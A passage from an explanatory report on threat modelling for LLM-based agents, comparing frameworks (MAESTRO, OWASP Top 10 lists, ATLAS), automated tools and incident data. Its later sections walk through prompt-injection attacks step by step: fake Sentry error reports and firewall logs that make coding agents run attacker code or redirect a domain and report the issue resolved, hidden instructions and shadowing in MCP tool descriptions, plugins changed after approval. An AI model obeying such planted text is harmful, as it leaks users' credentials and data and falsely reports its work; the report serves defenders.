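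The first of these steps raises a question about an assumption in the company's threat model, that the vendor would know about the document search. The team can now ask whether the vendor could learn or guess what other tools the assistant has. But because ATLAS describes what attackers do in general, the team still has to work out from its own diagram whether a ticket can carry a whole document. An analyst who looks only for attackers could also overlook the possibility that the model might copy a confidential passage into a ticket by mistake.

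### MAESTRO: seven layers

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced MAESTRO through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. It divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers, each with its own list of threats:

| Layer | Examples of threats |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | Hidden backdoors, theft of the model |
| 2. Data operations | Poisoned data, compromised retrieval |
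| 3. Agent frameworks | Malicious code in software libraries |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Compromised software packages, hijacked computing power |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Manipulated test results, sensitive data in logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | Attacks on AI agents that do security work |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Tool misuse, impersonated agents, manipulated goals |

Analysts assign the system's components to the layers, list the threats in each layer, and then look for attacks that cross layers. They then rate the threats by likelihood and impact, plan defences, and monitor the system. In Huang's example of a cross-layer attack, an intruder breaks in at layer 4 and plants data in the agent's store at layer 2. The next update trains the layer 1 model on that data.

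MAESTRO is still changing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, has ten layers in three domains. The Alliance's reference architecture for agents also has ten layers, and its domains cover infrastructure and knowledge, the agent's actions, and governance.

In the original version, Route C could start as a supply-chain attack at layer 3 or an integration risk at layer 7. The unwanted document search would be tool misuse, also at layer 7, and the leak would be a cross-layer threat, which gives an analyst a reason to connect the plugin to the documents. But Huang's layer lists include neither prompt injection nor tool descriptions. Prompt injection appears separately, under chatbots that accept a wide range of inputs, with an example about bypassing safety filters. An analyst using the layer lists might therefore inspect the plugin's code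 for malware but never read its description.

Analysts can also interpret the layers differently. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, put prompt injection at layer 1 and the effects of tools on outside systems at layer 4, although Huang's earlier list has tool misuse at layer 7. A company that compares threat counts per layer across several systems could therefore be measuring differences in how its analysts interpret the layers.

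### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, released the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025 as a companion to its Top 10 for LLM Applications. The list, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, has ten categories, coded ASI01 to ASI10: hijacked goals, tool misuse, abuse of identities and privileges, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory or context, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. It includes a real incident or published exploit for six of the ten, which makes it easier to explain to developers who have never done threat modelling.

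Route C falls under three of these categories. The altered plugin is a supply-chain weakness, a category that explicitly covers MCP components poisoned while the system is running. The hidden instruction hijacks the agent's goal, and the document search is tool misuse. This overlap could distort a ranking, because a team that counts findings by category would count one attack three times. A team also still needs a diagram, because it can agree that supply-chain weaknesses matter without noticing that its ticket tool is one.

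### Choosing between the frameworks

Shostack compares PHANTOM-B with six alternatives: ATLAS, MAESTRO, a risk analysis by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), OWASP's AI Exchange, OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, and Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF). The comparison doesn't cover OWASP's agentic Top 10.

| Framework | Detail | Threat uniqueness | Effort to use | Effort to learn | Best suited to |
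|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-B | Low | High | Low | Low | LLM users |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | High | Low | Medium | Low | Developers |
| AI Exchange | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Data scientists |
| Google SAIF | High | High | Low | Medium | LLM engineers |
| ATLAS | High | Medium | High | High | LLM users |
| BIML | High | High | High | High | LLM trainers |
| MAESTRO | Not evaluated | Not evaluated | High | Very high | Not evaluated |

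"Threat uniqueness" seems to mean how little the entries overlap with one another or with older frameworks. Shostack gives the OWASP list a low score partly because two of its entries, leaks of sensitive information and leaks of the system's instructions, are forms of STRIDE's information disclosure. A low score doesn't mean the threats are less serious. The ratings are Shostack's own judgements about a field where he has a competing product, and he doesn't report testing them on analysts.

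He says MAESTRO takes "very high" effort to learn because it doesn't use or align with the four-question framework. That is a fair warning for teams already trained in the four questions, but MAESTRO's steps match them more closely than he suggests. Splitting the system into layers corresponds to "What are we working on?", the two threat-finding steps to "What can go wrong?", and planning defences to "What are we going to do about it?" The match is weakest for "Did we do a good job?", because monitoring a system for new threats doesn't check whether the original analysis was sound.

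Supporters of MAESTRO argue that agents need a new framework. Huang accepts STRIDE as a starting point but says it does not cover attacks on machine learning, unpredictable agent behaviour, or interactions between agents. The security consultancy Bishop Fox points out that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, which makes it hard to draw as a single element. Leath and Huang add that an agent's model determines at run time which trust boundaries a request will cross.

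Leath and Huang illustrate this with an assistant that can run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. They found four places where data crossed a boundary without checks, each rated only medium severity. Together these formed an unchecked path from a user's message, through the model and its tools, to the database. The assistant also saved its conversations, so one successful injection could affect later conversations.

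This is a good argument for analysing whole attack routes, but it doesn't show that a team needs seven layers. An attack tree could connect the same four findings, and Leath and Huang don't compare their results with those of a team using STRIDE and attack trees. They also have a stake in the answer, since Huang devised MAESTRO and they built the scanner that produced the findings. For a system the size of the company assistant, a team could reasonably use STRIDE on the whole diagram, PHANTOM-B on the model's inputs and outputs, and ATLAS to detail the routes worth testing. MAESTRO is more useful to a company with many agents that communicate with one another.

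### Automation with rules and code scanners

Automated threat-modelling programs are meant to keep a threat model current as developers give the AI model new tools or change its instructions. The simplest apply fixed rules.

*Threat Modeling Software Development for LLM-Agent-Based Systems* (Laponina and Kostin) describes an extension to Threat Dragon, OWASP's program for drawing threat-model diagrams. The extension adds 27 attributes for describing components. An analyst draws the data flows by hand and fills in each component's properties, and the software then applies 38 rules. Each rule contains a set of conditions, an attack scenario from OWASP's documents, a STRIDE category and possible defences. If a component meets at least one of a rule's conditions, the software adds the threat to the diagram.

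The same diagram always produces the same threats, and an analyst can see which rule produced each one. But if someone records the shared folders as internal when guests can edit them, a rule that depends on that attribute won't apply. Since one condition is enough to trigger a rule, the software may also list threats that other facts about the system make impossible. Laponina and Kostin report positive feedback from Threat Dragon's leaders, but this doesn't measure how many real threats the rules miss.

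Leath and Huang's scanner, TITO, starts from source code instead of a hand-drawn diagram. In about three seconds, it found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats in their example assistant. Developers can run it on every proposed code change and see only the threats that the change introduces or alters.

Leath and Huang say that scanning source code currently covers only MAESTRO's first three layers well. For Route C, a scanner might detect that the application loads tool descriptions from a vendor, but it could not read a description that the vendor's server will send next month.

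Leath and Huang also report critical findings in every agent they scanned that had tool access. If so, the "critical" label is little help to a security team deciding which agent to review first. TITO produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent. It ranks them by how many threats each would address, but one that addresses ten minor threats may be less urgent than one that stops a single serious leak.

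### Threat models written by language models

Other tools use an LLM to find threats. *STRIDE GPT*, an open-source program, can work from a written description, a diagram or a folder of code. When it analyses code, one model plans the work and divides the system into subsystems, other model calls explore each subsystem, and a final pass combines the results. The program gives the models reference material from both OWASP lists and ATLAS, and can also draft attack trees and test cases.

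Version 0.20 of the program also checks the evidence for each threat. The model must quote the code it relies on, and ordinary software confirms that the quotation appears in the file. This catches invented code, but the model can still quote real code and draw the wrong conclusion about risk.

The release notes describe a more worrying fault in earlier versions. The program sampled files for its planning model in alphabetical order, so directories early in the alphabet could fill the whole sample. On crAPI, a deliberately insecure practice application, the plan left out two of the six services, but the program reported the analysis as complete. It also didn't distinguish a subsystem where the analysis had crashed from one where it had found no threats. A security team using these results to set its review order could have put unexamined components last. Version 0.20 samples files from every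 directory and records why the analysis of each subsystem stopped.

The same release fixed a security problem that let the tool's models read version-control folders, which sometimes contain access tokens. A tool that uses an LLM to read unfamiliar code needs its own threat model too. The release notes give no figures for how many real threats the tool finds or how many of its findings are false alarms.

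In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) describe a more ambitious design that was still mostly a plan at publication. Their tool would retrieve design documents, earlier threat models and monitoring data, and use an LLM to update the threat model whenever the system changed. It would then check that known changes to the system description alter the output as expected. For example, adding an outside plugin should add plugin threats to the list. In the only early trial, they asked ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo to model one simple application. It referred to the right frameworks and asked which to use, but that is little evidence of whether it could find the right threats. Jedrzejewski and colleagues also note that the field has no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model, so they would have to create one.

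*PriMod4AI*, by Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, measured more, but only for privacy threats. Its tool takes a structured description of each data flow and retrieves the seven most relevant passages from two collections. One covers LINDDUN, a seven-category privacy counterpart to STRIDE, and the other covers attacks on AI models, such as recovering private training data. An LLM then lists the threats to that flow and justifies each one.

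The researchers tested PriMod4AI with two models on a face-recognition login system with seven data flows and a self-driving system with 14. They first compared the LINDDUN categories it identified for each data flow with those identified by PILLAR, an existing LLM-based tool, after a human analyst had removed PILLAR's irrelevant findings. PriMod4AI found between 78% and 85% of PILLAR's combinations of data flow and category, depending on the model and the system. The tools often agreed, but PILLAR can also be wrong, and the researchers don't treat its findings as an answer key.

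They had no comparable tool for the attacks on AI models, so they checked how often their own two models agreed across all the threats. Agreement was 78% for the login system and 72% for the self-driving system, including threats that both models marked absent. The paper also gives Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, as 0.75 and 0.69. Those values are hard to reconcile with the percentages, because κ can't exceed about 0.58 and 0.47 if all the yes-or-no judgements are pooled, so the raw percentages are safer to rely on.

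Even those percentages may be too high. The researchers treated two threat names as the same if they shared more than a fifth of their distinct words. "Model inversion" and "model extraction" share one of three, so they count as one threat, even though inversion reconstructs private data and extraction copies the model. The two models also worked from the same system descriptions and reference collections, so they could easily agree while missing the same threat.

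Savaliya and colleagues acknowledge that they lack threats validated by experts. A stronger test would have several experts model the same system independently, then count how many of their threats the tool missed and how many of its additional threats they accepted as real. Using several experts would matter because they may disagree. The AI models used in the ThreMoLIA and PriMod4AI trials are far behind the best available in late 2026, so current ones may do better, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

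Until such tests are available, these tools depend on a person who can recognise a bad result. Shostack describes a student on one of his courses who called an LLM-drawn diagram "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries, even after the class had discussed why they matter. This is a single anecdote, but the mistake would be serious because an analyst looking for flows that cross trust boundaries would find none.

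The company assistant's team could let a tool suggest threats and flag code changes, but the team should check the boundaries and permissions itself against the running system. If the tool reports no threats for the document search, the team should confirm that the tool analysed it before considering whether to move it down the review list.

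## What do incident records say about which parts are exploited?

The company assistant's threat model already contains more routes than a small team can examine at once. One way to choose between them is to check which parts of similar systems have failed. In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a companion to the agentic Top 10 and the list that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used as their yardstick. Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgement, but for this one the project also collected 7,714 incident records and compared them with the practitioners' vote.

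### How OWASP combined votes and records

The records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, according to ReversingLabs, a security company whose article quotes the project's founder, Steve Wilson. The project built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a risk category. Of the records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort.

In the final ranking, the vote counts for three-quarters and the records for one quarter. The project leaders kept the records' share low because one unusual year of data could otherwise outweigh the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. Wilson says this was the first year with enough data to affect the ranking.

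Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells application security testing, gives the ranking and the changes since 2025:

| 2026 | Risk category | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 |
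| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

Excessive agency rose three places as companies gave models more tools and permissions, and both the vote and the records supported the rise. Unbounded consumption, in which an attacker uses few resources to make a system consume many, rose even further.

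Improper output handling fell five places in OWASP's ranking, although OWASP widened the category to include programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output. Those links can carry stolen data to an attacker. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says the category dropped "because everything above it got more urgent". The lower rank isn't a reason for a team to stop checking how its assistant displays replies.

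OWASP calls all 7,714 records incidents, but a vulnerability database mostly lists flaws, many of which researchers found before any attacker did. As Garrity's figures showed, attackers are known to exploit very few published flaws, so some of OWASP's records may describe flaws that nobody has attacked. The ranking would then reflect where researchers have looked as well as where attackers have succeeded.

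### Prompt injection and the low count

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would have missed the top ten based on incident records alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the records, the widest gap on the list.

The 75/25 weighting doesn't by itself explain how prompt injection stayed first. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the records, so if OWASP had averaged ranks, its score would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the one category where the vote and the records fully agree. If both placed it second, it would score 2 and take first place. OWASP must have combined something other than ranks, such as vote totals, or kept prompt injection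 first because of how it interpreted the low count.

OWASP attributes the low count of recorded injection exploits to what it calls the "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes its argument that teams fight injection hard, "so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the risk would be much more visible without the money and effort spent on defence.

The argument is plausible, but a public count also depends on how many attacks are attempted, noticed, published and filed under the right heading. In a hypothetical case, 100,000 attempts with a 1% success rate produce 1,000 successful attacks. If victims notice and publish 5% of those, and databases file 40% of the published cases under prompt injection, the public count is 20. Better defences would lower that count, but so would fewer attempts, more secrecy or different filing, and readers can't tell from the count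 alone which of these caused a drop.

There are also reasons to doubt that defences explain most of the gap. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, the models' own resistance probably isn't keeping the number of recorded injection incidents low, though narrow permissions and approval steps might be. Sensitive information disclosure also counts against this explanation, because practitioners ranked it second and presumably work hard to prevent it, yet it appears often in the records. Part of the difference between the two risks may be that many disclosures involve no attacker, as when an employee accidentally exposes confidential data by typing it into a chatbot.

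The larger problem is that the defence effect could explain away any low count. If we read many incidents as evidence that a risk is serious, and few incidents as evidence that defenders are taking it seriously, no count could lower the risk's rank. Someone could make the same argument for improper output handling.

Invicti says low counts "mean the defenses are working", which goes further than the evidence. Even if that were true across the industry, the counts would understate the risk to a new system with few controls, because other companies' defences wouldn't protect it.

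### Other explanations

Some successful injections probably never become public. In Route A, the mail log shows an ordinary message sent from the employee's account, and the employee may never have read the email that caused it. Victims who notice can have reasons to keep quiet. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, gives an example in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. An employee who ran a malicious file from a fake recruiter can't report it without admitting that they looked for another job on a company laptop.

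Reporting laws may not fill this gap soon. A European reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, but *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as "aimed elsewhere".

Underreporting affects every category of incident, so it can lower prompt injection's rank only if injections are harder to notice or more embarrassing to report than other failures. They may well be harder to notice, because a planted instruction may sit in a document that no person opens, whereas a customer who receives a false answer can complain about it.

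How incidents are filed could matter as much. OWASP's headings include a technique (prompt injection), a result (sensitive information disclosure) and a condition that makes an attack worse (excessive agency). Route A involves all three. A classifier limited to one heading may file a Route A incident under disclosure, because public reports usually describe the damage in more detail than the cause. EchoLeak, which used a planted email to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, could be filed under injection or disclosure. Filing by result would lower the count for injection and raise the count for disclosure, even if attackers did nothing differently.

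The 1,075 records that OWASP couldn't sort add to the uncertainty. If each of the 6,639 sorted records has one heading, the category in tenth place can hold at most 663. Prompt injection could therefore reach the top ten if enough of the unsorted records are injections whose cause nobody wrote down. 1,075 is only an upper limit on the number of such injections, but vague reports are likely to omit the cause.

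Database rules create another bias. Vulnerability databases suit flaws in a named product that its maker can fix. They normally leave out one company's own permission settings and the general tendency of models to follow planted text. AI-harm databases take in a different mix, which can be very broad. ReversingLabs doesn't name the one OWASP used, but the OECD's AI incident monitor, for example, lists *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), which summarises a story about AI that *prevented* fraud. Software then has to classify the story as an incident, a hazard or neither.

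A source that collects AI harms from the news would naturally contain many wrong answers, which may help explain misinformation's high count. Because a model can give a harmful answer without anyone having attacked it, security reviewers can't tell from the count how often someone planted the error, as in Route B. OWASP's concern about misinformation is still sound because, as Invicti notes, a wrong answer can now trigger a tool call or produce faulty code, not just mislead a reader.

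Finally, attackers may not use prompt injection much yet. A criminal who can steal a password or trick an employee into running a file has less reason to experiment with a model that may respond differently each time. In that case the low count would be accurate for now, but it could rise quickly once attackers have better tools or find more agents worth attacking.

### What would separate the explanations

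The filing explanation is the easiest to test. Researchers could take a random sample of OWASP's records and label each one twice, once for how the attacker got in and once for the harm. If prompt injection ranks much higher when they count by cause, filing explains much of the gap. An index with separate fields for cause and harm would help. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public collection of more than 7,000 entries, maps each one to OWASP's categories and charts the main attack vectors. Researchers would still have to check the labels against the original reports.

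Counting the records separately for each database would test how much each database's rules for accepting records affect the ranking. If injection is rare among numbered product flaws but common in the harm database, or the reverse, the combined ranking depends heavily on how many records OWASP took from each.

The best evidence of under-reporting is held by insurers and breach investigators, who see cases that victims never publish. If injection makes up a much larger share of their files than of public records, secrecy partly explains its smaller public share. A mandatory reporting rule that covered injection attacks would provide another test, since a sudden rise in reports on the day it took effect would be unlikely to come from a rise in attacks.

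Testing whether defences are stopping injections requires counts of attempts as well as successes. If OWASP is right, companies should be blocking many injections, and those with weak controls should suffer more successful ones than similar companies with strong controls. If attackers have little interest, both groups should see few attempts. Both explanations could be true, so a good study would estimate how much each contributes.

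### Attempts during 2026

Evidence of attempted attacks is hard to use. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing indirect injection tools to target AI agents. This weakens the explanation that attackers have no interest, but criminals may develop tools without using them widely, and the report's headline finding does not include an attack rate.

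OWASP also publishes round-ups of notable cases. The one for 1 January to 11 April 2026 covers eight major incidents, according to Claw Times, a news site about AI agents. In one, attackers used Anthropic's model Claude to automate reconnaissance and write exploits against Mexican government agencies. AI was the attackers' tool in that case, so the case gives little evidence about which component of an LLM-based system is weak. Eight cases chosen for their importance also can't show how common each kind of attack is.

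For a count of injection attempts to be useful, its collectors would have to state what they searched and what they counted. A simple scan of web pages would count Shostack's joke instruction on his own website as an injection. If one criminal sends the same email to 10,000 people, that could count as one attempt or 10,000. The collectors would also need to know whether a model read the text, whether it had any tools to misuse, and whether the attacker succeeded. Without those details, a rise in detections could mean more attacks, more jokes or a better scanner.

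### From risk categories to components

Reviewers examine components, so a team has to translate OWASP's categories before it can use them. For the company assistant, the translation might look like this:

| Risk category | Where reviewers would start |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Emails, shared documents, ticket text and memory notes entering the context; the code that carries out tool calls |
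| Sensitive information disclosure | Access to the mailbox and documents; the email and ticket tools that can carry text out |
| Excessive agency | Each tool's functions and permissions; approval steps |
| Supply chain | The ticket plugin, its vendor's server and the model provider |
| Data and model poisoning | The provider's training data and any further training by the company |
| Unbounded consumption | The loop that calls the model and tools; spending limits |
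| Misinformation | The document search and any action that relies on an unchecked answer |
| Hidden context exposure | Standing instructions and tool descriptions, especially any passwords in them |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search index for documents and memory |
| Improper output handling | The code that displays replies or passes them to other programs |

Some rows give a reviewer a clear starting point. For excessive agency, it is the system's permissions, which someone can read and reduce. For hidden context exposure, an SC Media article produced with OWASP relays the advice to assume that outsiders can discover standing instructions and tool descriptions. A reviewer can search both for credentials in an afternoon. For "vector and embedding weaknesses", the starting point is the index that finds related passages by comparing lists of numbers that represent their meaning.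 An attacker might poison its results or use it to infer what is in another customer's documents.

The top two rows are much less helpful because together they cover most of the diagram. Prompt injection can enter through almost anything the model reads, and confidential data can leave through almost anything it writes. The table also puts single components in several rows. The ticket plugin appears under supply chain and excessive agency, its description falls under hidden context exposure, and the text it returns can contain an injection. As with the agentic Top 10, a team that added up categories would count the same problem more than once.

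OWASP ranks risks for the industry as a whole, and a particular system's risks may differ greatly. Excessive agency is third on the list but barely applies to a chatbot without tools. A company that lets guests edit the documents its assistant searches may be at greater risk from the ninth category than from the fourth. The ranking is more useful for checking a threat model for omissions. If the company assistant's threat model omits excessive agency, for example, the team should find out why.

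OWASP's main design advice avoids some of these translation problems because it doesn't depend on the order. OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model and to limit what can happen next. In the assistant, this advice points to the code that executes tool calls and the permissions behind it, which Routes A, C and D share.

### The Binance theft

Some of the most important components in a real attack may not appear in any AI risk list. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story on the company's initial report, sets out the steps:

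- **June:** A member of the team that develops Binance's wallets (the software that stores and trades cryptocurrency) downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance later replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team.
- **September:** A second engineer interviewed for a job at a fictitious company, met its supposed chief executive by video and downloaded malicious code.
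- **20 October:** The attackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' computers.
- **29 October:** From one developer's computer, with credentials stolen from the other, they ran a script that began emptying the wallets. The first 233 million units of the currency XRP left in four minutes, and the transfers continued for nearly four hours.

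The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. Binance froze about $2.85 billion of the assets.

Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element. The rest of the attack used a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," he said. Segal's company sells a product that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in drawing attention to attacks that begin with a fake interview, but his description fits Binance's timeline.

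Neither article explains how the attackers used the AI tool. They may have injected instructions into it, or just typed requests from an engineer's computer and let it act with that engineer's access. OWASP's classifiers could reasonably file the theft under excessive agency, file it under prompt injection if more details emerge, or leave it unclassified. A single label would also hide reviewers' options. Narrower deployment permissions might have stopped the theft without any change to the AI tool, and so might running the recruiter's code on a disposable virtual machine, as Segal recommends.

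The case also shows that a list of successful attacks can leave out many that were stopped. Binance said it had detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026, but a public database of thefts would include only the attack that worked. The figure is the company's own count, and there is no indication that any of the 57 threats involved prompt injection.

The company assistant's capability table should therefore also include an attacker who controls an employee's computer. This attacker can write the employee's requests, read whatever the employee can read and call every tool through the assistant. A filter for planted instructions would not stop this attacker, because the instructions arrive as employee requests, which the assistant is supposed to obey. Limits on how much the assistant can search or send without a second person's approval would still apply.

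## How are tools and plugins exploited?

Routes A, C and D through the company assistant all depend on a harmful tool call. The call arrives with the employee's access token, so the mail or ticket service accepts it. Nothing in the request shows that an outsider's text prompted it.

### The confused deputy problem

The problem is older than language models. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to the system directory where it kept usage statistics, and it let users name a file for their debugging output. When a user named the billing file in that directory, the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permissions, not the user's.

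Hardy's users could supply only a file name, and a programmer could fix the compiler by checking each name against the user's own permissions. The company assistant takes in whole emails, and its developers can't reliably trace a tool call back to the words that caused it, so they can't look up whose permissions should apply. Checking the token isn't enough either because, as NHIMG points out, a token can prove a caller's identity without proving that the caller is the right one for that operation. Developers therefore have to limit what each tool can do, whoever caused the request.

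In the security guidance for the Model Context Protocol, "confused deputy" means a narrower attack that doesn't involve fooling a model. Some MCP servers act as go-betweens for another service, such as a mail provider, and use the same fixed identity with that provider for every application that connects. A user approves the connection once, and the provider records the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker then registers their own application with the go-between and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the provider finds the cookie, skips the approval page and sends a login code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges the code for access to the user's account. The go-between can prevent this by asking the user to approve each new application, on a page that shows where the code will go. If a vendor claims to have fixed its confused deputy problem, a reviewer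 should ask which of the two attacks it means.

### Hostile text in a tool's output

Developers use the monitoring service Sentry to collect error reports from their websites. Each site's code contains a public key that lets visitors' browsers send reports to Sentry but not read them, so anyone can copy the key and send a false report. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an attacker could use such a report to run code on a developer's computer. Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, calls the attack "agentjacking". It has four steps:

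1. The attacker copies the public key from a company's website.
2. The attacker sends Sentry a false error report containing a "resolution" that looks like Sentry's own advice.
3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix unresolved errors, and the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server.
4. The agent follows the advice and runs the attacker's code with the developer's privileges.

The attacker's code can then reach passwords, cloud keys and private source code. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Tenet's attack succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the code even when Tenet had told them to ignore untrusted data.

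The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry instead added a filter for one string, which an attacker can reword. Its position has some merit, because a public key was a reasonable design when only people read the reports and a false one might have wasted a developer's afternoon. Once a company connected Sentry to an agent that could run commands, strangers could use the same key to run code.

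When the team connected the two, a reviewer could have caught this by asking who can write the records the tool returns. Checking Sentry's reputation or looking for bugs in its MCP server would not have answered that question. For the company assistant, the equivalent question is whether customers can open tickets. If they can, any customer can put text into the ticket tool's output.

In August, Tenet extended the attack to firewall logs. *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026) explains that Cloudflare's firewall records the text of requests it blocks, so an attacker can plant an instruction by sending a request that the firewall will reject. When an analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads the instruction, redirects the company's domain to the attacker and reports the issue as resolved.

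In another version of the attack, Sentry's own AI, Seer, read a false report and repeated the attacker's fix as its own conclusion, which the coding agent then trusted. A reviewer who traced the text back only one step would have seen Seer as the author, so reviewers need to trace it back to the first person who could have written it.

### Hostile text in a tool's description

As in Route C, a tool's description can influence the model before anyone uses the tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated this with a tool that adds two numbers. The security company hid instructions in the tool's description to read a settings file and a private login key, then pass both to the tool in an extra argument. When the company connected the tool to the coding agent Cursor, Cursor followed the instructions. It asked the user to approve the tool call, but the approval window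 did not show the argument's contents.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to the same kind of adding tool and to a trusted email tool on a different server. The adding tool's description now contained a false rule about where to send email. Cursor sent every message to the attacker, even when the user named another recipient. Invariant Labs calls this attack shadowing. The attacker's tool never has to run, so it may not appear in the record of actions the user sees.

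Shadowing also shows a gap in the company assistant's threat model. In Route C, the documents leave inside a ticket, but the ticket tool's description could also lead the assistant to send them by email. Limiting what tickets can hold would not prevent that. The damage a plugin can do depends on all the other tools available to the same model, including ones from suppliers the company trusts.

A reviewer may catch hostile text by reading a tool's complete description before the team connects the server. The complete description is the text the model receives, including the notes on each argument, and the user's screen may show a shorter version. A mention of another supplier's tool is a good reason to stop. Because an attacker can avoid naming the other tool, the team also needs limits in ordinary code, such as a list of permitted recipients.

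### A plugin that changes after approval

Reading a tool's description once isn't enough if the supplier can replace it. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) used a server that offered a harmless "fact of the day" tool when the user installed and approved it. On its second launch, the server supplied a new description without notifying the user. The new description contained instructions about a different tool, which sends WhatsApp messages through a trusted server. When the user later sent a message, the agent addressed it to the attacker and added the user's chat history.

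The user still had to approve the message, but the approval window showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting, with the chat history out of sight to the right. A window that displayed the whole message and matched the number to the user's contacts would have given the user a fair chance to notice the attack, so SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) goes too far in arguing that the attack made approval prompts irrelevant. Isolating the malicious server from the rest of the computer would not have helped, because the attack worked through the words in the server's description.

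Invariant Labs also tried the attack without a malicious server by putting the instructions in a WhatsApp message to the target. The agent read the message when it listed recent chats and leaked the user's contacts. This took more work because the researchers had to make the message resemble the end of a chat record. They suggest that training may lead models to give tool output less authority than tool descriptions.

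Invariant Labs recommends pinning, in which the application accepts only the version of a tool that a reviewer approved. The application can compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of the tool's description and refuse the tool if the hash changes. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a similar comparison against an approved baseline, and the gateway blocks a tool call if the check itself hits an error.

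A team that pins plugins to a reviewed version of their code also needs to test that the pin works. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all let plugin marketplaces pin a plugin this way, but the agents requested the reviewed version and never verified that the code they received matched it. A reviewer could look for this flaw by changing a test plugin after approval and checking whether the agent still loads it.

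Pinning has limits even when it works. If a plugin runs on the vendor's server, the vendor can change what the server does with a ticket without changing the description. A pinned plugin also stops receiving security fixes until somebody reviews the next version.

A trusted supplier can deliver the hostile change too. In July 2025, an attacker used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add an instruction to the public source code of Amazon Q Developer's extension for the VS Code editor. The instruction was for the coding agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped it in an official release, but said a syntax error kept it from running. Amazon's own reviewers could have caught the token's excessive permissions or the code change. Customers' first chance to catch the instruction was to compare the new release with the old one before installing it.

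### Over-broad credentials

Credentials determine how far an attack can spread. The settings file that Cursor leaked in Invariant Labs' first experiment can hold credentials for other MCP servers, so one leaked file could give an attacker access to several services. Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify tokens with overly broad permissions as a common precondition for moving between services and for running up bills.

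The company assistant's ticket plugin only needs to create tickets in one queue. If its token can also delete tickets or read other departments' tickets, an attacker can do the same through a successful prompt injection. A reviewer can find these extra permissions without running an attack by comparing the token's permissions with what the plugin does.

The reviewer should also check which service each token is for. Some MCP servers accept a token that another service issued and pass it on, a practice called token passthrough. Someone who steals a token from one service could then use it at the next, and the logs might attribute the requests to the wrong party. The MCP guidance forbids servers to accept tokens that weren't issued for them. A reviewer can test this by presenting a token meant for a different service, which the server should refuse. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*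 notes that binding tokens to one service was not new in July 2026, so vendors have had time to adopt it.

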